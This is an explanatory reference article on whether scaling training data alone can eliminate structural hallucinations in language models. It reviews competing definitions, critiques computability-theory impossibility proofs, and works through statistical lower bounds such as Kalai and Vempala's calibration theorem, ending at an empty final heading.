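# Can more training data alone remove structural hallucinations in language models?

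## What is a structural hallucination?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write fluent text, but some of it is false. A chatbot may give the wrong birthday for a real person or cite an article that does not exist. Researchers call these errors hallucinations. They have become much rarer since the early models, but the newest systems still produce them, and some researchers argue that part of the problem is structural and would remain however much text developers used for training. The strength of that argument depends heavily on what "structural" means, and researchers who use the word disagree about its meaning.

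### How a language model produces text

Before text reaches a language model, software cuts it into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters, and replaces each token with a number. Developers usually create the list of tokens with byte-pair encoding, an algorithm that starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most common neighbouring pair. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to these models for researchers, points out that a list of whole words would not work because people keep coining new ones. The word "strawberry" may therefore reach the model as a few tokens, with no separate "r" in the input.

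Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until a token comes up that marks the end. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

p(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

where p(w₂ | w₁) is the probability of the second token given the first. After "The capital of France is", almost all of the probability falls on "Paris". For the opposite case Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, use the opening "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on" (Kalai is the first author). If the training text lacked that date, the model still has to continue the sentence, and a date is what usually follows those words.

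The probabilities come from training, which has two main stages. In the first, pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust its parameters, the numbers inside it, so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Mathematically, they minimise the average of −log p̂(x) over texts x from the training source, where p̂(x) is the probability that the model gives to x. Nobody labels the sentences true or false. OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) stresses that the model gets only examples of fluent language. This stage produces a base model.

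A base model continues text, which is not quite the same as answering questions. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) calls base models "completion machines" and describes the two usual steps of post-training, the later stage that shapes how the model answers. First, developers train the model on pairs of instructions and good responses. Then people rank alternative answers, a second model learns to predict those rankings, and reinforcement learning pushes the language model towards answers the second model scores highly. People who propose more data as a cure for hallucination usually mean more pretraining text.

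### What counts as a hallucination

In a post, OpenAI defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the preprint behind that post, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

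In this report, a hallucination is a plausible but false or unsupported statement that a language model presents as fact. Gibberish and "I don't know" are not hallucinations by this definition.

Researchers usually divide hallucinations into "intrinsic" errors, which contradict the prompt, and "extrinsic" errors, which contradict the world. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the history of these terms. "Hallucination" entered the field through machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. Summarisation researchers then used it for any passage that the source document did not support, even a true one. They called a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicted the document and extrinsic if it added something the document could not confirm. When people began asking chatbots questions without attaching a document, there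 was often no source to check against, and "extrinsic" came to cover errors about the world.

Huang and colleagues prefer the terms "faithfulness" and "factuality". In their example of a faithfulness error, a passage in the prompt places the source of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, but the model's summary places it in the mountain ranges. In their example of a factuality error, the model says Edison invented the telephone.

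A third possible yardstick is the training data, which is especially relevant when the proposed remedy is more data. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) count an answer as an extrinsic hallucination when it disagrees with what the model trained on, and they treat factual error as a separate problem. Suppose a model's training text ends in September 2023 and, after the 2024 Paris games, it answers "Tokyo" when asked for the most recent Summer Olympics. The answer is wrong but agrees with the training text, so it is a hallucination under the definition used here but not under theirs. Their definition is a problem for this report's question because adding newer text to the training set may turn the same answer into a hallucination, although neither the answer nor the world has changed.

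Liu and colleagues want everyone to state the standard they use to judge hallucinations. Suppose the prompt contains the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street", and the model, asked where Holmes lives, replies that he is fictional and has no address. A summarisation researcher may call that a hallucination, while a researcher on general question answering may not. Their definition requires a reference that determines what is true and a rule for resolving conflicts between sources. A response contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false according to that reference.

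The phrase "at least one" affects hallucination rates. If each claim in an answer has a 2% chance of being false, independently of the others, then an answer with ten claims has about an 18% chance of containing a falsehood. A hallucination rate therefore means little unless we know what it counts and which questions it covers.

### Competing senses of "structural"

Banerjee, Agarwal and Singla (2024), in *LLMs Will Always Hallucinate, and We Need to Live With This*, introduced the phrase "structural hallucinations" for errors that belong to "the mathematical and logical structure" of any language model. They argue that all hallucinations are structural because every stage, from collecting the training data to checking the finished answer, has a nonzero probability of error. They try to prove this with tools from computability theory. They also define hallucination very broadly, counting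 an answer that names one cause of the First World War and omits the others, even though each statement in it may be true.

In *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) trace structural hallucinations to the transformer, the network design behind most current language models. They argue that this design produces fluent continuations without any tie to the world, and that additions such as document search "can mask but never resolve" the fault. Their thesis is narrower than that of Banerjee and colleagues, who rule out improvements to the architecture as a cure. Ackermann and Emanuilov want a different architecture that can withhold an answer.

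*Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) uses the term more loosely. It calls hallucination a "structural byproduct of deep learning", meaning that hallucination comes from the same principles that let a network generalize beyond its training examples. The paper compares hallucinations to optical illusions, which people also do not regard as simple malfunctions.

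In *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Boudourides (2026) uses the term in yet another sense, for errors in the relations between items. A model might list real philosophers and real books but get wrong who influenced whom or which work cites which, and checking each item separately could miss the error. "Structural" here describes the form of the error without specifying its cause.

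### Boudourides's three tests

Boudourides tested his idea on gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, by asking it to rebuild three existing sets of records from memory.

The first was the 1911 edition of Roget's *Thesaurus*, which sorts English words under 1,000 headings. He drew 30 headings at random and asked the model for the nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs and cross-references under each. His main score was F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's terms that the book lists) and recall (the share of the book's terms that the model produced). F1 ranged from 0.07 for adverbs to 0.15 for nouns and adjectives. These scores are low partly because the prompt capped each list at 10 to 20 items, while a heading has 92 terms on average. But the cap would have allowed a recall of at least 0.40 for each word class, and the model never exceeded 0.11.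 Precision, which the cap does not affect, peaked at 0.32.

The words were at least on topic. They overlapped only slightly with the right heading, but far more than with the other 29. They were also modern, so the errors are more about a 1911 book than about English. The 1911 edition marks 262 of the terms under these headings as already obsolete, and the model produced none of them. Under "Dextrality", which for Roget meant right-handedness and the right-hand side, it listed words for skill, such as "adroitness" and "deftness".

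For the second test, he took 1,527 philosophers born between 1800 and 1850 and compared the model's answers with the public databases Wikidata and DBpedia. The share of the model's values that appeared in neither database ranged from 40% for citizenship to 90% for influences, and was 73% for death dates. The prompt let the model leave a field empty when it had no answer, so most or all of these values are wrong guesses that it could have avoided. But the databases also have gaps. Wikidata lists Bernard Bolzano as an influence on Carl Stumpf, while the model gave Franz Brentano. Stumpf studied under Brentano, so the database entry looks more at fault than the model's answer.

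The third test covered 50 publications on COVID-19 and the 638 records of works that cite them. The model recovered none of the 638. It named 53 citing works for 14 of the publications and none for the other 36. It also gave a DOI, the permanent code that identifies an article, for 12 of the 50 publications, and all 12 were wrong. The score of zero out of 638 sounds worse than it is, partly because it counts blanks, which are omissions rather than hallucinations in the sense used here. Some of the citing works also look too recent to have been in the model's training data. One has a DOI containing the year 2025, and OpenAI released gpt-4.1-mini in April of that year.

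The study has other limitations. Boudourides used one small model and one reply per record, and he matched strings strictly, so a close synonym counts as a miss in the thesaurus test. In the citation test, the F1 for publication dates is 0.30 under his main rule and 0.96 under a looser rule that accepts the right year. The network analysis adds less than the study's title suggests. As he points out, his way of building the graphs fixed much of their shape in advance, and he declines to interpret the rankings of the most central terms. The cross-references are better evidence of distorted relations, since the book contains 8 of the 104 links between headings that the model proposed. His tests show that this model reproduces such records badly from memory, but he never varied the training data, so the tests cannot show whether a larger training set would help.

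### A working definition

None of these senses fits the question of whether more data would be enough. If every error is structural, the word cannot separate the errors that data would cure from the rest. If "structural" means "caused by the transformer", it settles the cause before anyone has looked at what data can do. The following definition is therefore this reference's own:

A structural hallucination is an error whose rate stays above some positive floor no matter how much text of the same kind developers add to the training data, if everything else stays the same.

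Let h(N) be the rate at which a model hallucinates on a fixed range of questions after training on N examples. The hallucinations are structural if h(N) stays above some fixed number ε > 0 for every N. If h(N) were 1/N, they would not be structural, because enough data would bring the rate below any such ε, even though it would never reach zero. If h(N) were 0.05 + 1/N, they would be structural, because the rate would stay above 5% however much data was added. A single wrong answer therefore can't show whether a hallucination is structural, since that depends on how the rate changes as the training set grows.

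Scaling training data alone, "with all else fixed", means adding more text of the same kind while the model design, training objective, output method and access to tools stay the same. Doubling the size of a general web crawl would qualify, but adding a national register of births to fill a known gap would not, because that is a different kind of text. Connecting the model to a search engine or rewarding it for saying "I don't know" would not qualify either.

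Developers usually change several things between releases, which may include the amount of data, the number of parameters and the post-training, so a drop in hallucinations from one release to the next does not show that more data caused it. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI reports far fewer errors for gpt-5-thinking-mini than for the older o4-mini. The newer model also gave slightly fewer correct answers, and it made fewer errors because it declined to answer much more often.

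People who call hallucination inevitable may have any of three claims in mind:

1. The error rate never reaches exactly zero.
2. The error rate stays at a sizeable level.
3. No method of any kind can remove the errors.

The first claim could be true even if a model gave only one false answer in a billion, which few users would notice. The second claim requires showing how high the floor is as well as that it exists, because the working definition gives no number and allows a floor as low as one in a billion. The third claim covers much more than training data, including search, databases, proof checkers and anything else engineers might attach to a model.

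Banerjee and colleagues assert the first and third claims but not the second, because they accept that better models may hallucinate less often. OpenAI denies the third, arguing that a model can abstain when it is uncertain, but agrees that accuracy will never reach 100%, since some questions have no answer that anyone could find. The dispute is partly about what the model must still be able to do. A model that replies "I don't know" to everything never hallucinates, as Kalai and colleagues observe, but it is useless. To be worth arguing about, the third claim must therefore require the model to be useful, for example by still answering a fair share of the questions put to it.

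### Four examples

A stranger's birthday is the standard example of an arbitrary fact that no pattern in other data reveals. Knowing a person's name, job and home town does not help predict the day, and a blind guess is right about once in 365 tries. More text of the same kind will contain some birthdays that were missing before, but it will also mention new people without giving theirs. Applying the definition here means determining whether the share of questions that the text leaves unanswered shrinks towards zero or settles above it, which depends on which strangers people ask about.

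Counting the letters in a word is a different sort of problem, because the prompt already contains the answer. Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, and two other chatbots did about as badly, with some answers as high as 6 and 7. The usual explanation is that models receive text as tokens rather than individual letters. If that is right, training on more text would not remove the obstacle. *CharBench* (2025), a set of tests on single characters, gives some reason to doubt this explanation, because counting errors were more closely related to how many times the letter occurs than to how the word splits into tokens. According to *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026), leading models of November 2025 gave the right count for "strawberry" but still made mistakes on variants such as a misspelling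 with an extra "r". There are signs that developers had trained the models on the famous question, so a right answer to it is weak evidence that the error rate has fallen for such questions in general.

Invented citations usually differ from the birthday case in how often the facts appear in the training data. Authors want readers to find their work, so a typical article is listed on web pages, in CVs and in other reference lists, and a model has many chances to learn it. Models have still been notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be how a neural network stores references, which is less reliable than a database of titles. If so, the errors could persist even where the training text contains the right reference many times. A citation to an obscure report that one website mentioned once is much closer to the birthday case.

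Malformed JSON differs from all of these. JSON is a format for exchanging data between programs, and its rules about brackets, commas and quotation marks are so strict that one missing bracket can make a file unreadable. Such a mistake makes no claim about the world, so it is not a hallucination, structural or otherwise. It is a useful contrast because JSON's rules are regular and appear in every example of the format. OpenAI says of two similar cases, spelling and matching parentheses, that errors "disappear with scale". Correctly formatted JSON can still contain wrong content, however. Boudourides asked for all his records in JSON and obtained usable ones for all 30 thesaurus headings, but at most about a third of the terms in any field matched the book.

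## Do proofs from computability theory show that no dataset is large enough?

Banerjee and colleagues write that "a larger training set, no matter how large, cannot eliminate structural hallucinations". They base this claim on theorems about the limits of formal reasoning and computation that Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s. The theorems are undisputed, but most of the steps in applying them to chatbots fail.

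### Undecidability and diagonalisation

A decision problem is a collection of yes-or-no questions, usually infinite, such as "Is n a prime number?" for every whole number n. It is decidable if a single program can answer every question correctly in finite time, and undecidable if no program can. Turing's example of an undecidable problem is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will stop on a given input or run forever.

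If a program H could always correctly determine whether any given program stops on a given input, someone could use it to write another program, D. D takes the text of any program P and uses H to find out whether P would stop when given its own text. D then does the opposite, running forever if P would stop and stopping if P would run forever. When given its own text, D would therefore stop if and only if it runs forever. This is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

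The method of building something that differs from every item on a list goes back to Georg Cantor, who used it in 1891 to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Mathematicians call it diagonalisation because the new object differs from item 1 in place 1, from item 2 in place 2, and so on down the diagonal of a table.

The undecidability of the halting problem only rules out a single program that can correctly tell, for every program and input, whether the program will finish. For any particular program and input, the answer is either "yes" or "no", so a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" gets that question right. Useful tools also exist for the halting problem. Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko, in *Proving Program Termination*, describe tools that try to prove that a program will finish. These tools must be correct whenever they answer, but they may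 return "unknown". *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* proves that, for one standard type of machine, a fast program can settle the question for a share of programs that approaches 100% as the programs get larger. This result is limited because most random programs on that machine soon run off the end of the memory tape, and the interesting ones may all be among the rest.

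### Banerjee and colleagues' argument

Banerjee and colleagues imagine that a model outputs a sentence they call S_H, which asserts that "there exist true facts beyond the facts in my training database". If S_H is false, the model has stated a falsehood. If S_H is true, they argue, nothing in the training data can verify it, and they count an unverifiable output as a hallucination too, so the model hallucinates either way.

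But S_H is easy to verify. No finite dataset lists every sum of two whole numbers, so we can know that some true facts are always missing without knowing which ones. The proof wrongly treats verifying that some fact is missing as the same as verifying a particular missing fact. If a model outputs S_H, the output is true and well supported. The proof also assumes, without argument, that the model outputs S_H. The proof correctly concludes that no dataset contains every truth, but it doesn't follow that a model must make errors. A model may work out a sum it never saw in training, and it may abstain when it lacks a fact.

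Next they suppose that the fact is in the data and ask whether the model can retrieve it. They treat the model as a machine M that should accept only the correct string. They argue that a method for deciding whether M does this would also solve the acceptance problem, which is to decide whether a given machine accepts a given input and is undecidable. The proof as written has a gap, because a machine might accept the correct string and others as well. The standard repair is to alter M first so that it rejects every other string. Even then, the proof rules out only a program that could inspect any machine and determine whether it accepts only the correct string. Retrieving a fact doesn't require such a program. For example, a program that searches a finite phone book can find the right number every time, although it cannot predict the behaviour of arbitrary machines.

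They reuse this proof for intent classification (working out what the user is asking), replacing stored facts with possible meanings. The same objection applies. Their example of a misreading is the question "What is the meaning of lead?", which may be about the metal or about leadership. People find it ambiguous too, and a model can ask which one the user means.

Banerjee and colleagues apply the halting problem to the generation of an answer. They argue that a model cannot determine in advance when it will stop, and therefore what it will write, so it "can generate anything at all", including falsehoods. To show that the halting problem applies to language models, they cite a result that a model can simulate a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. But *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) proves this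 for a model with an external memory that can grow without limit. Schuurmans notes that without that memory, a deterministic model that reads inputs of bounded length is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states.

For such a machine, halting is decidable. If the vocabulary has V tokens and the model reads the last N of them, it can see only Vᴺ different inputs once its window is full. A long enough output must therefore repeat a window, and from then on a deterministic model repeats itself forever. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, later achieved universality without the external memory. They got Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001 to apply the 2,027 rules of a universal machine correctly, but instead of external memory, their method needs text that can grow without limit. In practice, as they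 note, generation stops at an end marker or a maximum length. With a cap of 10,000 tokens, every run ends, and running the model shows where.

Even without a cap, "unpredictable" does not imply "can generate anything". For example, a program can run some other program to the end and then print "done". No general method can predict whether such programs will ever print anything, but the only thing they can print is "done".

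A better reason to think that a model could produce any text is that models that pick tokens at random usually give every token at least a little probability, so every text up to the length limit has some chance of appearing. This doesn't depend on the halting problem, though, and a developer can avoid it by having the model always take the most likely token. The resulting errors may also be negligibly rare. If one answer in a trillion were false for this reason, a service that gave a billion answers a day would produce such an error about once every three years.

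Their last proof concerns fact-checking. They assume an ideal model B, itself a Turing machine, that gives the perfect response to any prompt, and they count any departure from B's exact wording as a hallucination. If B answers "It is Paris", then "Paris" is a hallucination. They then claim that no fact-checker can turn every answer into B's answer in a fixed number of rounds of correction. But they give the checker access to B, so it can replace the model's answer with B's, making every answer perfect after one round. They overlook this because they replace the language model with an arbitrary machine that may never produce an answer, and then treat a successful correction as a sign that the machine produced one.

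If no such B exists, the obstacle is the lack of a perfect reference, which is a real limit on practical fact-checking. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025), which defends its own impossibility theorem, interprets the incompleteness and halting arguments in much the same way, as more about detecting hallucinations when access to the truth is limited than about how a model arrives at its answers.

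Banerjee and colleagues also ran a demonstration on chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The prompt asks for a random five-word sentence, then for the phrase "Exactly five more words left" in front of it, and then for further countdown phrases in front of that until no more will fit. Another phrase can always be added, so the correct answer has no beginning. Each chatbot gave a finite answer, which the researchers treat as confirming all of their paper's assertions, but no person could write the full answer either. The prompt also mistakenly tells the model to write "Exactly five more words left" when ten words are still to come, so a model that obeyed would have to state a falsehood.

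### A truth function that no model matches

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, give a much better proof. They ignore how a model works and treat it as any computable function that takes a text and always returns a text. They represent the truth as a function f that gives exactly one correct output for each input. A model hallucinates with respect to f if, no matter how much it trains on examples of f, it still disagrees with f on at least one input.

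They then construct an f that every model on a list fails to match. Suppose for simplicity that every answer is a whole number. Each row below is a model, and a model gets a new row each time it trains on more data, so the full list covers every model at every stage of training.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **4** | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Model 2 | 5 | **1** | 3 | 0 |
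| Model 3 | 8 | 7 | **2** | 10 |
| Model 4 | 0 | 2 | 5 | **9** |
| Truth, simple version | 5 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Truth, stronger version | 5 | 3 | 4 | 11 |

The simple version sets the correct answer to each question by adding one to the number on the diagonal. Model 1 is then wrong on Question 1, Model 2 on Question 2, and so on, so every model makes at least one error, although Model 2 gets Questions 1 and 3 right. The stronger version adds one to the highest answer given by any model down to the diagonal. On Question 3, for example, Models 1 to 3 answered 2, 3 and 2, so the correct answer is 4. Model 1 is then wrong on every question, Model 2 is wrong from Question 2 onwards, and every model on the list makes infinitely many errors.

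The construction works for any list of models that a program can generate, and the training stages of a single model form such a list. Training on more data only moves the model to another row of the list, and f differs from every row.

This is sound mathematics, but it starts with the models and then constructs a truth to contradict them. It proves that for every model there is some possible truth that the model gets wrong, not that the actual facts about birthdays or capital cities form such a truth. Xu and colleagues apply the result to the real world by saying that their formal world is part of it. In a sense it is, because one can ask a model to name a number one larger than the number it is about to give. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025), which extends the construction to probabilistic models, gives a similar example: "Generate a grammatically correct sentence that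 you are incapable of generating." It counts a refusal as a failure, even though nobody can produce a sentence that they are incapable of producing and the reply "I can't do that" is true.

Xu and colleagues also list more ordinary tasks that take too long for a model to compute. There are 2ⁿ strings of n letters over a two-letter alphabet, which is more than a billion for n = 30, so a model limited to a few thousand tokens of output cannot list them all. Another example is deciding whether statements in Presburger arithmetic, the theory of adding and comparing whole numbers, are true. An algorithm can decide every such statement, but in the worst case the time it needs grows doubly exponentially with the statement's length. A model with less time than that cannot decide every statement correctly, and training it on more examples does not increase the time it has.

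This limit is real and does not depend on data, but it applies to the hardest cases and does not force the model to say anything false. In the preprint behind OpenAI's post, Kalai and colleagues give the example of asking a model to decrypt a message, which may be beyond any practical computer. They accept "I don't know" as a valid answer.

Xu and colleagues concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and claim only that a model that answers some unseen questions will be wrong "in some formal world". They also hold that their theorem does not apply to models with databases, search engines or other outside sources, which supply information about f that the training examples lack. So they claim that errors are inevitable for models that learn only from examples, but they do not rule out removing them by other methods.

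### Infinitely many errors can be rare

A model can make infinitely many errors and still have a low error rate. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) uses a similar construction to conclude that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional", but this does not follow. Suppose that users ask Question 1 half of the time, Question 2 a quarter of the time, Question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that is wrong on every question after the twentieth makes infinitely many errors, but users run into one only about once in a million questions.

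Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, turn this observation into a theorem. They accept the diagonal argument and even strengthen it, with a single truth function that defeats every computable model at once. They then measure errors by how often they occur:

HP(h) = Pr(h(S) is not an acceptable answer to S)

where h is the model and S is a question drawn at random from those that users ask. They prove that there is a training procedure that brings HP(h) below any positive level one chooses, with any desired confidence short of certainty, once the training set is large enough. This holds whatever the truth is and however users choose their questions, as long as every question has an acceptable answer.

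The training questions must be drawn independently from the same distribution as the questions users will ask. Every training answer must also be acceptable, or at least the most frequent answer to each question. The amount of data required depends on the distribution. To know that amount in advance, the developer also needs a guarantee about how many of the questions will be short.

The training procedure in the proof is rote memorisation. The program stores every question with its answer, repeats the stored answer when a question comes up again, and otherwise returns a blank. This works because almost all the probability falls on a finite number of questions, and a large enough training set will contain nearly all of them. Suzuki and colleagues generally count a blank as a hallucination. Under this report's definition it is an abstention, so with clean data the program never hallucinates,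 even if its training set is tiny. More data only increases the share of questions it can answer.

With 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ strings of 20 characters, and the memoriser's training data may have to include most of them. Suzuki and colleagues prove that no cleverer procedure can avoid this exponential growth under such weak assumptions. If the training set is too small, there is always some set of correct answers and some distribution of questions for which the expected error rate is at least one half. This is because they assume no connection between the answers to different questions, which makes every fact arbitrary. Real language is full of patterns, and Suzuki and colleagues take the result as a reason to look for assumptions that reflect those patterns.

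The theorem shows that diagonalisation does not imply a floor on the error rate. It does not settle whether actual language models have such a floor for some other reason, because developers do not train them by rote on clean samples of their users' questions.

Stronger assumptions can lead to very different conclusions. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) discusses a learner that sees strings from an unknown language and must produce new strings that belong to it. Work from 1980 had shown that identifying the language is often impossible, even when the learner has a list of the candidates. But for every countable collection of languages (one whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on), some method of producing strings makes only finitely many errors. For some larger collections, no method works, however high the allowed hallucination rate. A learner can therefore fail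 to identify the whole truth and still produce only correct statements from some point on, though perhaps from a narrow range.

### A system that never hallucinates

Kalai and colleagues give a simpler counterexample in the preprint behind OpenAI's post. Their system has a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It looks up answers to the questions in the database, such as "What is the chemical symbol for gold?", calculates sums such as 3 + 8, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. If the database and the calculator are correct, it never hallucinates. It can also answer sums that appear in no dataset. By the reasoning of Xu and colleagues, it would be wrong in some formal world, but only one where 3 + 8 is not 11.

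This disproves the claim that no method can remove hallucinations, at least as Banerjee and colleagues state it. One might object that the system is not a language model, and Kalai and colleagues do separately argue on statistical grounds that models trained only to match their training text will make errors. One might also object that the system answers too few questions to be useful.

Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, uses computability theory to show a limit on how much a system can answer if it may abstain but must never be wrong. A standard set of axioms for arithmetic proves some sentences and refutes others, but no program that always replies can answer "yes" to every sentence the axioms prove and "no" to every sentence they refute. A system that is never wrong must therefore abstain on infinitely many sentences that the axioms settle, because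 if there were only finitely many, a programmer could supply those answers by hand. No dataset will remove this limit, though it does not apply to simpler domains such as Presburger arithmetic. Imamura stresses that the result does not estimate how often real models hallucinate.

These proofs support only the weakest of the three claims about inevitability, and only for programs that must answer every question. In a rich enough domain, such a program will get some questions wrong whatever its training data, so its error rate never reaches exactly zero if users might ask any of those questions. But the rate could still fall towards zero as the data grows, in which case the errors would not be structural by the working definition. The proofs do not support the claim that the rate stays sizeable, because undecidability and diagonalisation do not determine how often users will ask the questions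 that a model gets wrong.

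## Why does a model trained on true text still state false facts?

Computability theory does not show how often a model will be wrong, but a statistical argument quantifies this for base models on arbitrary facts, such as strangers' birthdays. The argument holds even if every sentence in the training text is true.

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, give the example of a post saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday because of the good reviews. People write many such posts, so a model that predicts text well has to treat them as likely, but any that the model makes up is almost certainly false. They prove that a calibrated model states falsehoods of this kind at a rate close to the missing mass, which is the probability that the next statement drawn from the source does not appear in the training data.

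### Estimating what the training text left out

Nobody can measure the missing mass directly, because it is the total probability of statements absent from the sample. Alan Turing found a way to estimate it, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. The estimate is the number of items that appear exactly once in the sample, divided by the sample size.

Suppose a training set contains ten statements of birthdays. Four give Albert Einstein's, three give Marie Curie's, and the other three are each about a different person who appears only once. Turing's estimate is the share of statements about people who appear only once, so there is roughly a 30% chance that the next statement will be about someone new.

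This works because a statement removed at random from the ten can stand in for the next one, since both come from the same source. The other nine lack the removed statement only if it was one of the three that appeared once, which happens 30% of the time. An estimate from ten statements is very rough, but the likely error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of statements. For a language model's training data, Turing's estimate is the singleton rate, which Kalai and Vempala call the monofact rate.

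### Kalai and Vempala's theorem

Kalai and Vempala imagine a fixed source of text that contains no false statements. The training data are n documents drawn independently from it, each containing at most one fact. The model then generates text without a prompt.

Calibration here applies to the meaning of statements. A model is calibrated if, for example, all the statements it generates with a probability of one in a million have an average probability of one in a million in the source, and the same holds for every other probability. A calibrated model need not match the source exactly. It may spread its probability evenly over a large group of statements it cannot tell apart, even if only a few of them are true.

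Now suppose that 20% of what the source will produce next is absent from the training data. A calibrated model must devote about 20% of its own output to unseen statements. It has no way of telling which of these are true, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, so nearly all of that 20% is false. The theorem makes this precise. With a probability of at least 99%,

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts ÷ number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

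where miscalibration is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how far the model is from being calibrated. If half of all lunch posts appear exactly once in a large training set, a calibrated model that writes such posts will make up about half of them. The result holds for any learning algorithm, so it does not depend on the transformer.

No one could prove a much higher minimum hallucination rate from calibration alone. Kalai and Vempala describe a procedure that repeats facts from the training data most of the time and otherwise picks an unseen statement at random. It would be a terrible language model, but it is almost perfectly calibrated and hallucinates no more often than the singleton rate.

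However, the bound is useless for birthdays. Each person has one correct birthday and 364 wrong ones, so the third term is 300/364, or 0.82, which is larger than any realistic singleton rate. The bound also doesn't account for prompts or abstention.

### From judging statements to generating them

Kalai and Vempala later worked with Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang on OpenAI's preprint, which fixes these gaps with a more general argument. They argue that a model that generates only valid statements can also recognise them, so a model that is bad at telling valid statements from errors must also be bad at generating valid ones.

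The argument uses the following symbols.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| V and \|V\| | the set of valid statements, and how many there are |
| E and \|E\| | the set of plausible but false statements, and how many there are |
| p(x) | the probability of statement x in the training source, which is zero for every x in E |
| p̂(x) | the probability that the model generates x |
| err | the probability that the model generates a statement in E |
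| err_iiv | the error rate on the "Is it valid?" test described below |
| δ | the gap between how often the model and the source produce statements with p̂(x) above 1/\|E\| |

The test starts with a fair coin. On heads, the examiner draws a statement from the training source, which is always valid. On tails, the examiner picks a false statement from E, with equal chances for each. The test-taker has to say whether the statement is valid. Any language model can take this test if we use its probabilities as a classifier: answer "valid" when p̂(x) is above 1/|E|, and "error" otherwise. The four researchers prove that

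err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

One of the two errors the classifier can make is to accept a false statement. Each false statement appears in the test with probability 1/(2|E|), but the model generates each accepted one with probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as high. Accepted false statements therefore add at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

The classifier may also reject a valid statement. Let B be the set of all statements at or below the threshold, and p(B) the share of the source's output that falls in B. The source produces only valid statements and supplies half of the test, so rejected valid statements make up p(B)/2 of the test. By the definition of δ, the model generates statements in B with probability at least p(B) − δ. At most |V| statements in B are valid, and the model generates each with probability at most 1/|E|, so together they account for at most |V|/|E|.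 The model therefore generates false statements in B with probability at least p(B) − |V|/|E| − δ. Adding the two cases gives the inequality.

Suppose the source states the birthdays of 100 people equally often, and a model has learned 80 of them. There are 100 true statements and 36,400 false ones. The model gives each birthday it knows a probability of 1/100 and spreads the remaining 20% evenly over the 7,300 possible statements about the other 20 people. Each gets 1/36,500, just under the threshold, so the classifier rejects them all. It is wrong only about the 20 true ones, which come up in 10% of tests. The model and the source both produce the 80 known birthdays 80% of the time, so δ is zero. The inequality then gives a minimum error rate of 0.197, and the model's actual error rate is 0.199.

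This model could avoid every error by stating only the 80 birthdays it knows. The inequality allows that, because δ would then be 0.2 and the floor would fall below zero. But pretraining favors a model that guesses the other 20 birthdays, because the pretraining loss, the average of −log p̂(x), grows very large if the source often produces statements to which the model gave almost no probability. If the model gave just 0.1% of its probability to the 20 people it knows nothing about, it would err only about once in 1,000 statements, but its average loss would be 6.67 (using natural logarithms), compared with 5.79 for the model that guesses.

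The same reasoning explains why δ should usually be small. If we multiply the probability of every statement above the threshold by s and rescale so that the total is still 1, the slope of the loss with respect to s has magnitude δ at s = 1. If δ is not zero, a small change in s lowers the loss, so training has not yet found the best setting. A large network can probably make such a simple adjustment, and training should find it.

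However, this loss is an average over the whole source, and developers can train only on a sample of it. A model that sees the same sample many times may memorise it and become overconfident. For example, in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, on data about materials. Its calibration error on new examples was higher after three or five passes over the final training set than after one.

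### The birthday calculation

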